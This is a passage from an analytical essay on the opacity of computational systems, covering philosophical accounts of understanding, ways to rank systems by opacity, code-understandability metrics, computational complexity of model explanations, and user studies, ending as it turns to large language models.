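This makes it risky to infer how opaque a system is from how well people understand it. If a loan officer cannot explain why a scoring program rejected an applicant, the program may be very opaque, or the bank may never have trained her. If the engineers who built the program can explain the decision, the program may be simple, or they may have worked on it for five years. To judge how opaque the program is, one also needs to know how much effort these people have made and how much they knew when they began.

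It also means that we can improve someone's understanding either by changing the system so that it is easier to understand or by giving the person more time, training or tools. Only the first makes the system less opaque on Beisbart's definition.

### Does opacity get its degrees from understanding?

Beisbart infers that opacity comes in degrees because understanding does. This inference is not valid as it stands, because an all-or-nothing notion can depend on a graded one, as breaking the speed limit depends on speed.

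Opacity comes in degrees because the difficulty of understanding does, and this would be true even if understanding itself had no degrees. Some safes are much harder to open than others, although a safe is either open or shut. Similarly, some outcomes would take far more work to understand than others even if people could only understand an outcome completely or not at all. Beisbart also mentions that people ordinarily speak of things as more or less difficult to understand, which is a better reason for his conclusion.

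If understanding does come in degrees, however, then how hard a system is to understand, and so how opaque it is, depends on how well the person has to understand it. A climate scientist can learn the general explanation of HadCM3's figure of 0.44 metres fairly easily. She may need experience of many runs to say which way the figure would move if the clouds were different. She will probably need a new run for each way of treating the clouds to say by how many centimetres it would move, and nobody can give all such answers in advance.

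The difficulty can also rise at different rates as understanding deepens. In Conway's Game of Life, the rules are easy to learn, but their consequences are very hard to predict. A short proof in unfamiliar notation may be hardest at the start. The reader understands nothing for the first hour, but has little left to work out once she has learned the notation.

Beisbart's definition does not specify how much understanding he means. This hardly weakens his claim that climate simulations are opaque, because people are far from having the abilities he cares about. But to say that one system is more opaque than another, we have to specify what level of understanding a person is trying to reach.

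### Explanations that leave things out

A simplified explanation may be enough when only a limited level of understanding is needed. Humphreys wrote that ignoring some details can increase understanding. Scientists routinely use idealised models, which leave out or deliberately distort parts of what they represent. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls the useful distortions "felicitous falsehoods". Will Fleisher has applied the same idea to machine learning, where engineers often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it.

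Philosophers disagree about how false an explanation can be and still give understanding. De Regt and Höhl agree with Elgin that an explanation need not be true at all. They point out that Newton's theory of gravitation still helps people understand things, although physicists now consider it false. Khalifa requires an explanation to be at least approximately true. He says that scientists like Joseph Priestley, who explained burning by a nonexistent substance called phlogiston, were at most on the right track.

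Baumberger holds that whether an idealised model improves understanding depends on what the explanation is for. The model can improve understanding if its errors are negligible for that purpose, or if people gain enough from its being easier to use. Kelp's scale has less room for idealisation, because nobody can *know* something false. He could still say that people use a false model to learn true things, such as that a longer pendulum swings more slowly.

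A simplified explanation does not teach the reader the details it omits. Someone who has read an excellent short explanation of HadCM3 has still seen almost none of its computations. If those computations are relevant in Humphreys's sense, the model is as opaque to her as before. On Beisbart's account, the short explanation can make a modest level of understanding much easier to reach, but a high level remains just as difficult.

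A person with a false explanation may wrongly think that she understands. Khalifa gives the example of a doctor who makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis and so misunderstands why the patient has those symptoms. Kelp imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant is descended from tiny elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can adapt the story and draw many conclusions from it, but this does not help her understand how elephants evolved.

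One way to tell a helpful simplification from a misleading one is to check whether it gives the right answers about what would happen if things were different. The simple pendulum formula does this for changes to the length of the rod, but not for changes to the width of the swing, which according to the formula makes no difference. Baumberger therefore says that to grasp an idealised model well, people need some awareness of where it departs from reality and when this matters.

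The same applies to a simple explanation of a complicated scoring program. The explanation might be that a higher income would have got the applicant the loan, which is true for most rejected applicants but false for the few whom the program rejected for some other reason. An applicant who has only the explanation cannot tell which group she is in.

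## Can any two systems be ranked by how opaque they are?

Once we fix the level of understanding a person is trying to reach, we can ask which of two systems makes that level harder to reach. This is simple if there is only one thing to understand about each system. But one scientist may know exactly what procedure her program follows but be unable to find an error in its code, while her colleague may be able to read all the code of a neural network without knowing what procedure the network has learned. It is not obvious which system is more opaque.

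### Four ways to divide opacity

Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning divides opacity into three forms. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, list them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale at which people use them. According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Burrell never defines opacity itself, and the third form is a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity.

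Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and illiteracy and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people. She asks what they know about a computation:

- its algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs
- how the code carries out that algorithm
- what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data

Creel argues that people can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. They knew the algorithm but not everything the code was doing. Even people who know both may miss errors, because cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading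 the program.

Facchini and Termine instead divide opacity by what the user wants to understand. *Access opacity* makes it hard to understand how a system is built and works. *Semantic opacity* makes it hard to say what the system's stored information or reasoning steps mean. *Link opacity* arises when scientists use a system to model something, such as a disease, and learn too little from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws involved.

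Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, list eight sources of opacity, to help engineers choose a remedy for each. They sort these into three groups:

- Architectural: the system is complex, or it represents information in a way that is foreign to people.
- Analytical: people lack the skills and background knowledge, the tools, or resources such as time and computing power.
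- Socio-technical: people depend on experts whose work they cannot judge, knowledge has been lost, or somebody is hiding the details.

Only some of these divisions make it hard to put systems on a single scale. Burrell sorts opacity mostly by its causes, as do Mann and colleagues, and opacity with different causes can still fit on one scale. We can measure a walker's delay in minutes, for example, whether hills or mud caused it. Creel, like Facchini and Termine, lists different things to understand, and these are harder to combine. Making the code easier to read does not necessarily help someone who wants to know what a network has learned.

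### A simulation, a proof and a neural network

The table compares three kinds of system, using Creel's divisions and two of Facchini and Termine's. The entries are rough judgements about what a trained reader would find.

| | Climate model | Computer proof of the four-colour theorem | Deep neural network that classifies images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm** | Equations known, but patches obscure the rest | Known | Training method known, learned method unknown |
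| **Code** | Very large, with parts that affect one another | Readable with effort | Simple units, but a map of them explains little |
| **Run** | Too many steps to follow | Too many cases to check | Too many calculations to follow, and possible surprises in the training data |
| **Meaning of the parts** | Mostly clear | Clear | Mostly unclear |
| **Link to the subject** | Mostly clear | Does not arise | Often unclear |

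When climate modellers join many smaller models together, they add patches that programmers call *kludges*. These bits of code make the combined model work but have no basis in the theory. Creel thinks they can change the algorithm, so a model that looks tidy on paper may follow rules that nobody wrote down.

A neural network's training data can also affect it in unexpected ways. Researchers at Google generated pictures to show which features one of their networks used to identify dumbbells, and many of the pictures included forearms and biceps. The researchers suspected that the training pictures never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this discovery as learning about the run, because the researchers could not have made it by reading the code.

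The parts of a network are hard to interpret because, as Facchini and Termine explain, its numbers are just the values that keep its prediction errors small. A number in a climate model, by contrast, usually stands for something familiar, such as the temperature of a patch of ocean.

The last row of the table concerns Facchini and Termine's argument that the usual ranking of systems can change with the context. In research on human vision, they write, scientists regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based programs, because the networks also help explain how something like a brain could see. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a decision tree (a series of simple questions that leads to an answer) equally opaque, because neither reveals the mechanism.

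These examples are about understanding a subject through a model, which Baumberger distinguished from understanding the model itself. A biologist can easily follow a short decision tree yet learn nothing from it about how the disease develops. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that scientists can understand a phenomenon by using a model that is neither simple nor transparent. It is therefore best to separate link opacity from the difficulty of understanding a system's outputs.

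### Ranking systems without a single scale

We can sometimes rank two systems without deciding how much each row of the table matters. Let us call one system more opaque than another if it is harder to understand in at least one respect and easier in none. If dᵢ(A) is the difficulty of understanding system A in respect i, then A is more opaque than B when

dᵢ(A) ≥ dᵢ(B) for every i, and dᵢ(A) > dᵢ(B) for at least one i.

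Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, because it can leave some pairs unranked. If we leave out the last row of the table, the climate model is more opaque than the proof, because its algorithm, its code and the meaning of its parts are all harder to understand, and nobody can follow every step of either run. But the rule probably does not rank the climate model against the neural network, because the climate model's code seems harder to understand, while the network's parts seem harder to interpret.

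Being unranked is different from being equally opaque. If the climate model and the network were equally opaque, tidying a small piece of the climate model's code would make it less opaque than the network. But its code would probably still be harder to understand than the network's, and its parts would still be easier to interpret, so the pair would remain unranked.

To rank such a pair, we have to give each respect a weight, and the right weights depend on who is asking. Creel's example is a program that diagnoses patients. A method called LIME fits a simpler model to the program's behaviour around a single case and gives the doctor a short list of reasons. For example, the diagnosis is flu because the patient is sneezing and has a headache but no fatigue. Creel thinks a step-by-step record of the original program would be useless to the doctor, although it could help engineers find some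 kinds of fault. The doctor should therefore give most weight to the algorithm, while the engineers should give more to the code and the run. They could agree about how hard each part is to understand and still disagree about which of two programs is more opaque.

### Opacity as a curve

The same problem can arise even when everyone is interested in the same part of a system, because people may need to understand it to different levels. In an invented example, one reader studies two scoring programs, and the table shows the total time she needs to reach each level of understanding.

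| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict ordinary outputs** | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| **Explain failures** | 200 hours | 40 hours |

B is more opaque to someone who only has to predict ordinary outputs, because it takes five times as long to understand as A, while A is more opaque, by the same factor, to someone who has to explain the failures.

Averaging the hours does not solve the problem. The average is 101 hours for A and 25 for B, which makes A seem about four times as opaque, but the long task dominates this average. If we compare ratios instead, the two factors of five cancel out and the systems are tied. With either method, we still have to decide which level of understanding matters.

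Specifying a purpose can let us rank A and B. Suppose a bank wants to train some loan officers to predict the program's ordinary outputs and one engineer to explain its failures. With ten officers, the training takes 220 hours for A and 140 for B. With 50 officers, it takes 300 hours for A and 540 for B. The totals are equal at 20 officers, so a bank with more than 20 could reasonably call B the more opaque system for its purposes, while a bank with fewer could reasonably choose A.

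A curve therefore represents opacity better than a single number does. The curve shows how much effort a given kind of reader needs to reach each level of understanding. If one system's curve is never below another's and is sometimes above it, that system is more opaque whatever level is required. If the curves cross, as they do for A and B, the ranking depends on the level required.

We can also fix the time the reader spends and compare how much she understands. With five hours for each system, she can predict the ordinary outputs of A but not of B. With 50 hours for each, she can explain the failures of B but not of A. The system that a rule favours can therefore depend on how much time the rule allows.

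For an essentially opaque system, the curve stops short of complete understanding, because no amount of effort would take a human being any further.

This picture treats effort as one quantity, but a reader may need training or expensive equipment as well as time. It also assumes that the levels come in a fixed order. An engineer might be able to explain a program's failures but not predict its ordinary outputs, because she can investigate each failure after it happens. In that case, we need a separate figure for each ability, which again gives us only a partial order.

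### Is machine learning more opaque than simulation?

Boge and Grünke attribute the opacity of simulations to their complexity. They separately discuss deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, and ask whether either method has a unique kind of opacity. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* reports that Boge later argued that machine learning does. People may not know how a simulation works in detail, but with machine learning they may also not know what the model represents, because the network itself picked out features of the data.

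This is a good reason to think that a large network is usually harder to understand than a physics-based simulation. The explanation of HadCM3's sea-level figure uses equations about things like heat and water, so a scientist can reason that a warmer ocean will expand. The corresponding explanation for a network is that it started with certain numbers and training adjusted them to reduce its errors on certain examples, but that gives her almost nothing to reason with.

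But simulations can be harder to experiment with. The climate model HadCM3 can take months to finish a run, whereas a trained image classifier usually needs less than a second. Someone who wants to know how changing the input affects the result could try a huge number of inputs on the classifier before HadCM3 had finished a single run. She would learn much more about which changes affect the classifier's answers, though she might still not understand why.

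Both categories are also broad. The perceptron, an early neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives 1 if the total is above a certain value and 0 otherwise. With three inputs, anyone can work out what it will do. Simulations vary too. Beisbart mentions Saam's argument that in the social sciences, opacity is a persistent concern with only one kind of simulation.

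Even a deep network need not be opaque in every way. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard considers five common properties of such networks and argues that each of two kinds of opacity stems from only one of them. A network could therefore have the other four properties without being opaque in that way.

So typical large networks are plausibly more opaque than typical physics simulations to someone who wants to know what the parts mean or what rules the system follows. But not every product of machine learning is more opaque than every simulation. Computer scientists have formal results that rank some classes of model, but only for precisely defined questions about them.

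### Does opacity belong to the system or the reader?

Greif, like Humphreys, treats opacity as relative to a model's users, and he adds that users may want different things from the model. On this view, transparency is how intelligible a model is to its users, so we cannot determine it from the algorithm alone.

An example from Mann and colleagues supports him. Many businesses still use programs written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, but the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring and most courses stopped teaching the language decades ago. A company's payroll program may therefore become more opaque to its staff even if nobody changes its code.

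Yet Mann and colleagues also write that a deep neural network is "objectively more opaque" than a hand-coded rule-based system. This is compatible with Greif's view. How hard a staircase is to climb depends on the climber, but adding a hundred steps makes it harder for everyone. Similarly, we could call one system objectively more opaque than another if some relevant kinds of reader find it harder to understand and none find it easier. This gives another partial order of systems, this time based on comparisons across readers.

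By this standard, Mann and colleagues' example holds for many pairs of systems but not all. Most readers would find a perceptron with three inputs much easier to understand than 50,000 hand-written rules that programmers have been patching for 30 years.

Greif has another argument for looking beyond the algorithm. He compares the computational elements of a model to the letters of an alphabet, which mean nothing by themselves. In a painting, by contrast, a single brushstroke may be enough to represent an object. Somebody could therefore know how every element of a computer model works and still not know what the model as a whole represents. This does not make the elements' properties irrelevant, because knowing what rules a program follows usually makes its outputs easier to explain.

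## Can the opacity of a system be measured?

A full measurement of opacity would be a curve showing how much effort a given kind of reader needs to reach each level of understanding. Producing one would take many readers and many hours, so researchers usually measure something easier. They count the parts of a system, calculate how much computation it takes to answer questions about it, or test what people can do with it, and these methods often give conflicting results.

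### Counting parts

The easiest method is to count something in the system. For a machine-learning model, this might be the number of input features (the facts about each case that the model uses), the number of rules, or the depth of a decision tree, meaning the largest number of tests it can apply to a case before giving an answer. Engineers also count the weights that are not zero, and call a model with few of them *sparse*. People use all these counts as proxies, hoping that they rise and fall with the difficulty of understanding the model.

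Programmers have had proxies for software since the 1970s. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a program, so every branch adds to it. A year later, Maurice Halstead proposed counting symbols instead. His "volume" is

V = (N₁ + N₂) log₂(η₁ + η₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of operators and operands (such as plus signs and variable names), and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of *different* operators and operands. A program of 100 symbols has a volume of 400 if 16 of them are different and 500 if 32 are.

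In 2017, SonarSource introduced a measure called Cognitive Complexity. It gives a program a point for each break in its straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points when one is nested inside another. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) compares it with McCabe's cyclomatic complexity on two short programs. One program picks the prime numbers out of a list, using a condition inside a loop. The other draws a random number and prints a message that depends on it. The prime-number program has the lower cyclomatic complexity, 2 against 3, but the higher Cognitive Complexity, 3 against 1. Finding out which program is harder to understand requires testing them on readers.

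### Fifty pieces of code and 63 programmers

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 measures with how well people understood code. Most describe the code itself, 11 describe its documentation, and five describe the programmer's experience or how widely programmers use the outside components in the code. The researchers took 50 methods, which are small named pieces of a Java program, from ten popular systems. They asked 63 people, mostly bachelor's students but also 13 professionals, to try to understand up to eight methods each.

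The participants could search the web. When they were ready, they said whether they had understood the method. If they said yes, the method disappeared from the screen and they answered three questions: what a name in the code meant, what a call to another part of the program was for, and why the method used a certain outside component.

None of the 121 measures correlated more than weakly with any of the results. The strongest correlation with the number of right answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about −0.16, for a measure of how coherent the code's wording is. Readers tended to give slightly fewer right answers when the wording was more coherent, though the researchers had expected coherence to help. Combining many measures raised the correlation with right answers to 0.37. But the researchers' predictions of how long a reader would need were wrong by about two minutes on average, and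 the average reader needed less than two and a half minutes.

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example that helps explain why the measures did so badly. Four lines of code fetch a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores, and add it to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, so they would score highly on readability measures. But a programmer who has never used the component that fetches the cookie cannot tell whether it might return nothing or cause an error, because that information is not in the code being measured.

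The design of the study also made it harder for the measures to succeed. The researchers left out methods that seemed too trivial or too complex, and kept those with roughly 30 to 70 lines. The study therefore shows that the proxies are poor at ranking pieces of code of similar size, where people cannot easily see which is harder. A program with a million lines is still usually harder to understand than one with ten.

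### How much depends on the reader?

In the same study, scores varied about as much between people reading the same method as between methods read by the same person. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2025) suggests that differences between readers can hide the effect of the code.

Kapitsaki and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment in which three master's students with similar skills had corrected errors in 28 Java methods. In the original experiment, models based on measures of the code predicted how long a correction would take, with a typical error of about 30%. Kapitsaki and colleagues gave the same methods to seven bachelor's students in Cyprus, whose skills differed much more. This time, the best models had errors of 42% and 48%, and the researchers found no correlation between the measures and the students' times.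 When several students corrected the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest.

Groups of three and seven are far too small to support firm conclusions. But if the explanation is right, it undermines the proxies less than it seems to, because Beisbart's definition of opacity specifies the kind of reader. A measure that works only among similar readers could still measure opacity for readers of that kind.

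*GazePrinter* (2026), which concerns a tool that shows novices where experts look in unfamiliar code, notes that cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity each give a piece of code the same score however much a programmer has learned. This would be a serious fault in a measure of the programmer's understanding, but it is an advantage in a measure of opacity, because opacity is fixed for a given kind of reader.

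### Which kind of understanding do the proxies track?

Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. They found that people take longer over code with high Cognitive Complexity and rate it as harder to understand. They found mixed results on whether people also give more wrong answers about it.

They also describe a study of exam answers from an introductory programming course. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were related to how well students could work out a program's output by hand, but not to how well they could explain in plain English what the program did. Beisbart's Susan, who had checked every step of a simulation without understanding its result, had the first ability but lacked something like the second. We may learn from counting branches how hard it is to follow a program's steps, but very little about how hard it is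 to understand what those steps do together.

Some programs are hard to understand even though their parts are simple. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) cites an experiment that measured people's brain activity as they read code. Complex algorithms took more mental effort even when they consisted of simple constructs and so scored low on the usual measures of complexity.

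Researchers have looked for better signals than these counts. One idea is to use warnings from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that other programs are free of certain errors, on the theory that code that is hard to verify will also be hard for people to understand. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) reports that these warnings did not help predict how well people understand code.

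### Measuring how hard the questions are

Another method is to choose some questions about a system and work out how much computation it takes to answer them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer.

An invented example shows what their questions mean. A bank gives applicants 4 points for a high income, 3 for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and it approves anyone with at least 6 points. Ann has everything except a guarantor, so she has 9 points and gets her loan. We can ask:

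- What is the smallest number of Ann's features that would have to be different for the bank to reject her? The answer is one, because without the high income she would have only 5 points. This is the *minimum change required*.
- What is the smallest set of her features that guarantees approval, whatever the others are? Her income and her job are enough, with 7 points between them, and no single feature is. This is a *minimum sufficient reason*.
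- How many of the possible applicants with a high income does the bank approve? The other three features can be combined in eight ways, and six of these bring at least the 2 points still needed. Barceló and colleagues call this *counting completions*.

With four features, anyone can answer by listing all 16 possible applicants. With 50 features there are more than a quadrillion, so it matters whether there is a quicker way.

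Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and most experts believe none exists. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a computer can quickly check a "no" answer, for example with a single counterexample. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP problem. *#P-complete* problems involve counting the solutions, and experts believe these are even harder.

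Barceló and colleagues found the following:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

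The linear models here are perceptrons, which add up weighted features as Ann's bank does. The results for trees also hold for a slightly wider family of diagrams, in which branches can rejoin as long as no question appears twice on the same path.

### Why trees and linear models change places

Neural networks are at least as hard as linear models and trees for every question in the table. Linear models are easier than trees when we want to find the smallest sufficient reason, but harder when we want to count.

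To find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a computer can start with the features that count most towards the decision and add others in order of importance until the result is certain. This does not work for a tree. Suppose a tree has approved Ann. A set of her features is a sufficient reason if it blocks every path that ends in rejection. Checking a set is easy, since the computer can go through the paths one by one. But the feature that blocks the most paths may leave others that only several more features can block, so the computer may have to try very many combinations to find the smallest set.

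Counting is easy for a tree because its paths divide the possible applicants into separate groups. If there are ten yes-or-no features and a path tests three of them, the path covers 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 possible applicants. Adding up the applicants covered by each path that ends in approval gives the total. A linear model does not divide applicants this way. Very different combinations of features can reach the pass mark, and nobody knows a quick way to count them that works for all weights.

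Two further results from Barceló and colleagues make this last difference less important in practice. If the weights are small whole numbers, like the bank's points, a computer can count the completions quickly. Even if the weights are large, it can quickly estimate the number to any chosen accuracy. Under standard assumptions, a computer can't do either quickly for neural networks.

Even so, the table's ranking of trees and linear models depends on the question, just as the ranking of two scoring programs depends on the level of understanding a reader needs.

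The table also does not distinguish shallow neural networks from deep ones, because networks with only a few layers are already in the hard classes. Using a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues show that the minimum-change question is harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Their result requires limiting the precision of the weights and relies on an unproven assumption. It does not show that adding a seventh layer to a six-layer network makes the question any harder.

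### Two easy models can make a hard one

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) extend this work to ensembles, in which several models vote on the answer. They find that even an ensemble of two linear models is hard to explain.

Suppose one model approves every applicant with at least 100 points, another approves every applicant with at most 100 points, and the bank requires both approvals. The bank then approves only applicants with exactly 100 points. To find out whether any such applicant is possible, a computer has to decide whether the points for some set of features add up to exactly 100. Each model alone is very simple, but this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

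With decision trees, the number of models matters much more. Bassan and colleagues show that a computer can find several kinds of explanation in polynomial time if the ensemble has only a few trees. Large ensembles remain computationally hard to explain even when every tree is tiny.

These results count against using size as a proxy for opacity. Shrinking each tree in a large ensemble while keeping the same number of trees reduces the number of parts, but in the worst case the ensemble is still hard to explain. An engineer who wants to make it easier to explain would do better to keep a few larger trees.

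Settling for less certainty can also make an explanation harder to find. Suppose we want a set of features that makes approval very likely but doesn't guarantee it, and from which no feature can be left out. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that finding such a set is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem), even for a single decision tree. If the set has to guarantee approval, the same task takes only polynomial time. A computer can start with all the features and drop the unneeded ones one at a time, because adding a feature to a set that guarantees approval never removes the guarantee. This method doesn't work when approval only has to be likely, because adding a feature can make approval less likely.

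In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review work on two kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe changes that would have altered a model's output, and semifactual explanations describe changes that would not have. They conclude that both kinds are often hard to compute, and prove that under certain assumptions both are also hard to approximate.

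### Hard for a computer or for a reader?

A complexity class describes how the work grows in the worst case across a whole family of models, so it does not give any one model a degree of opacity. A neural network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to a hard family, but anyone can answer all these questions about it by trying its eight possible inputs. No one could keep track of a linear model with 10,000 features, even though it belongs to an easy family. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one, and they point out that most definitions refer to people.

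The time a computer needs to find an explanation also differs from the effort a person needs to understand the model. A rejected applicant who learns from a program that a guarantor would have got her the loan has one answer about one case, just as scientists learn one thing from each new run of the climate model HadCM3.

But the questions are well chosen. Finding the minimum change required is close to one of the abilities on Hills's list, working out what would have had to be different for another outcome. Complexity results are also useful because people can often make up for their own limits by using a computer, but they cannot count on this for large models if the question is hard for computers too.

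### Testing people

The most direct method is to give people a task that requires understanding the system and see how well they do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered their main hypotheses.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in one part of New York. Most had the help of a linear model, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. About half the people with each model could see its weights, and the rest could see only its predictions. The remaining participants had no model. For ordinary flats, the two models predicted the same prices when rounded to the nearest $100,000.

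After ten practice flats, the people who had a model guessed what it would predict for a new flat. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The distance between their guess and the prediction shows how well they could anticipate the model.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, and those who could see all the weights of the eight-feature model were worst, though the researchers had not planned this second comparison. Showing people all of a model's weights can therefore leave them less able to predict what it will do than showing them only its predictions.

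Neither of the other two methods fully accounts for this result. Both models are linear, so they are in the same complexity class, yet one was much easier to anticipate than the other when people could see the weights. Counting features ranks the models correctly in that case, but it gives a model the same score whether or not people can see its weights, and seeing the weights also affected how well people did.

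### People who saw the weights missed the mistake

The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom, whether or not buyers would want that many, so its price for this flat was much too high.

People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, although they had all they needed to spot the problem. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model. On ordinary flats, people with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions.

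Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tested possible explanations on new participants:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the weights make people correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first gave their own estimates, without a model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear effect with it |

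The researchers suggest that the weights gave people so much information that they overlooked how odd the flat was. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because drawing attention to the flat removed the difference.

When the model had two features, the people who could see its weights were best able to anticipate its predictions, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model was more opaque to them. To catch the mistake, they also had to notice something strange about the flat and know roughly what such flats are worth, and neither of these is part of understanding the model. The researchers had used the weights to work out which flats the model would get wrong, but they had a reason to look for such flats and plenty of time.

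An error-catching test therefore measures how useful a display is to a person making decisions, and measures opacity only indirectly. A test of opacity should use questions about the model itself, such as how much lower its predicted price would be if the flat had one fewer bathroom. Someone who understands the two-feature model can immediately answer $350,000.

The experiments used one simple kind of model, and the participants were laypeople. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that the results might differ for experts, for other kinds of model or in fields such as medicine.

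### Thinking that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a system would take much less work than testing them, but their answers can be unreliable. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, reanalysed 440 evaluations from the study of 121 measures. Programmers said they had understood the code in 304 of these evaluations, but they answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of the 304 and got at most one right in 89.

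Some of the wrong answers may come from poor memory, because the code disappeared before the questions came. But Scalabrino and colleagues found the same problem when they interviewed five experienced programmers. The researchers chose a method that readers in the main study had spent a long time on, and that some had wrongly thought they understood. Three of the five programmers said they understood it, but when asked to describe exactly what it did, one of the three realised he did not know why it contained a loop.

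People can also be more confident in one model than in another without following it more closely. In the first experiment on flat prices, people with the clear two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

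A proxy can also have this weakness if people judge it by how readers feel. SonarSource first evaluated Cognitive Complexity by checking whether developers fixed the code it flagged, which they did in 77% of cases. This shows that developers found the warnings reasonable, but not that they had misunderstood the flagged code more than other code.

### From test results to a measurement

A test still has to produce a number. Scalabrino and colleagues combine a reader's answers with her speed in the formula

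score = a × (1 − t / t_max),

where a is the share of questions she answers correctly, t is the time she takes and t_max is the longest time that any reader took over the same piece of code. A reader who answers everything correctly in half the longest time scores 0.5. So does a reader who gets two of the three questions right in a quarter of the longest time. Somebody who answers everything correctly but takes longer than anyone else scores 0, exactly like somebody who understands nothing.

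The formula combines how much a person understands with how much effort she has put in, whereas an effort curve keeps them separate. The share of readers who can do a task after five minutes, an hour and a day would be more informative.

De Silva and colleagues compare pieces of code in pairs, which avoids the need for a fixed scale. They trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict human results for 150 pieces of Java code. The models often did no better at predicting the score of a single piece than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. But when the results were averaged over many readers, the models beat the baselines in almost 97% of the set-ups at predicting which of two pieces was easier to understand, or whether the two were about the same. They were less reliable at predicting which piece an individual programmer would find easier.

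This is encouraging for measuring opacity, because it suggests that people can rank systems for a typical reader without first agreeing on a unit. But nearly all the data (12,100 of 12,540 measurements) are students' ratings of the readability of short pieces of code whose makers had deliberately removed most of the difficult algorithms. The models may therefore have learned mainly what makes code look easy.

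A bank also cannot learn from a ranking whether its loan officers understand a program well enough to use it, because even the easiest program to understand may be too hard for them.

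## How opaque are large language models?

The company that builds a large language model has complete information about it in one sense, because it has every weight and can record every calculation behind any output. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. But a person with all this information still wouldn't know why the model gave one answer and not another, just as Beisbart's Susan had checked every step of a simulation without understanding its result.

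The calculations follow a simple plan. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers of units called neurons process the information at each token. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

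The parts of a large language model are hard to interpret because they don't match the concepts people use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain that a typical neuron does many seemingly unrelated jobs. Researchers think this is partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Researchers have measured how much of a large language model's internal computation they can put into readable terms, and how much a reader can learn from the reasoning it writes, but nobody has measured the full curve of how understanding of such a model changes with effort.

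### Building a readable stand-in

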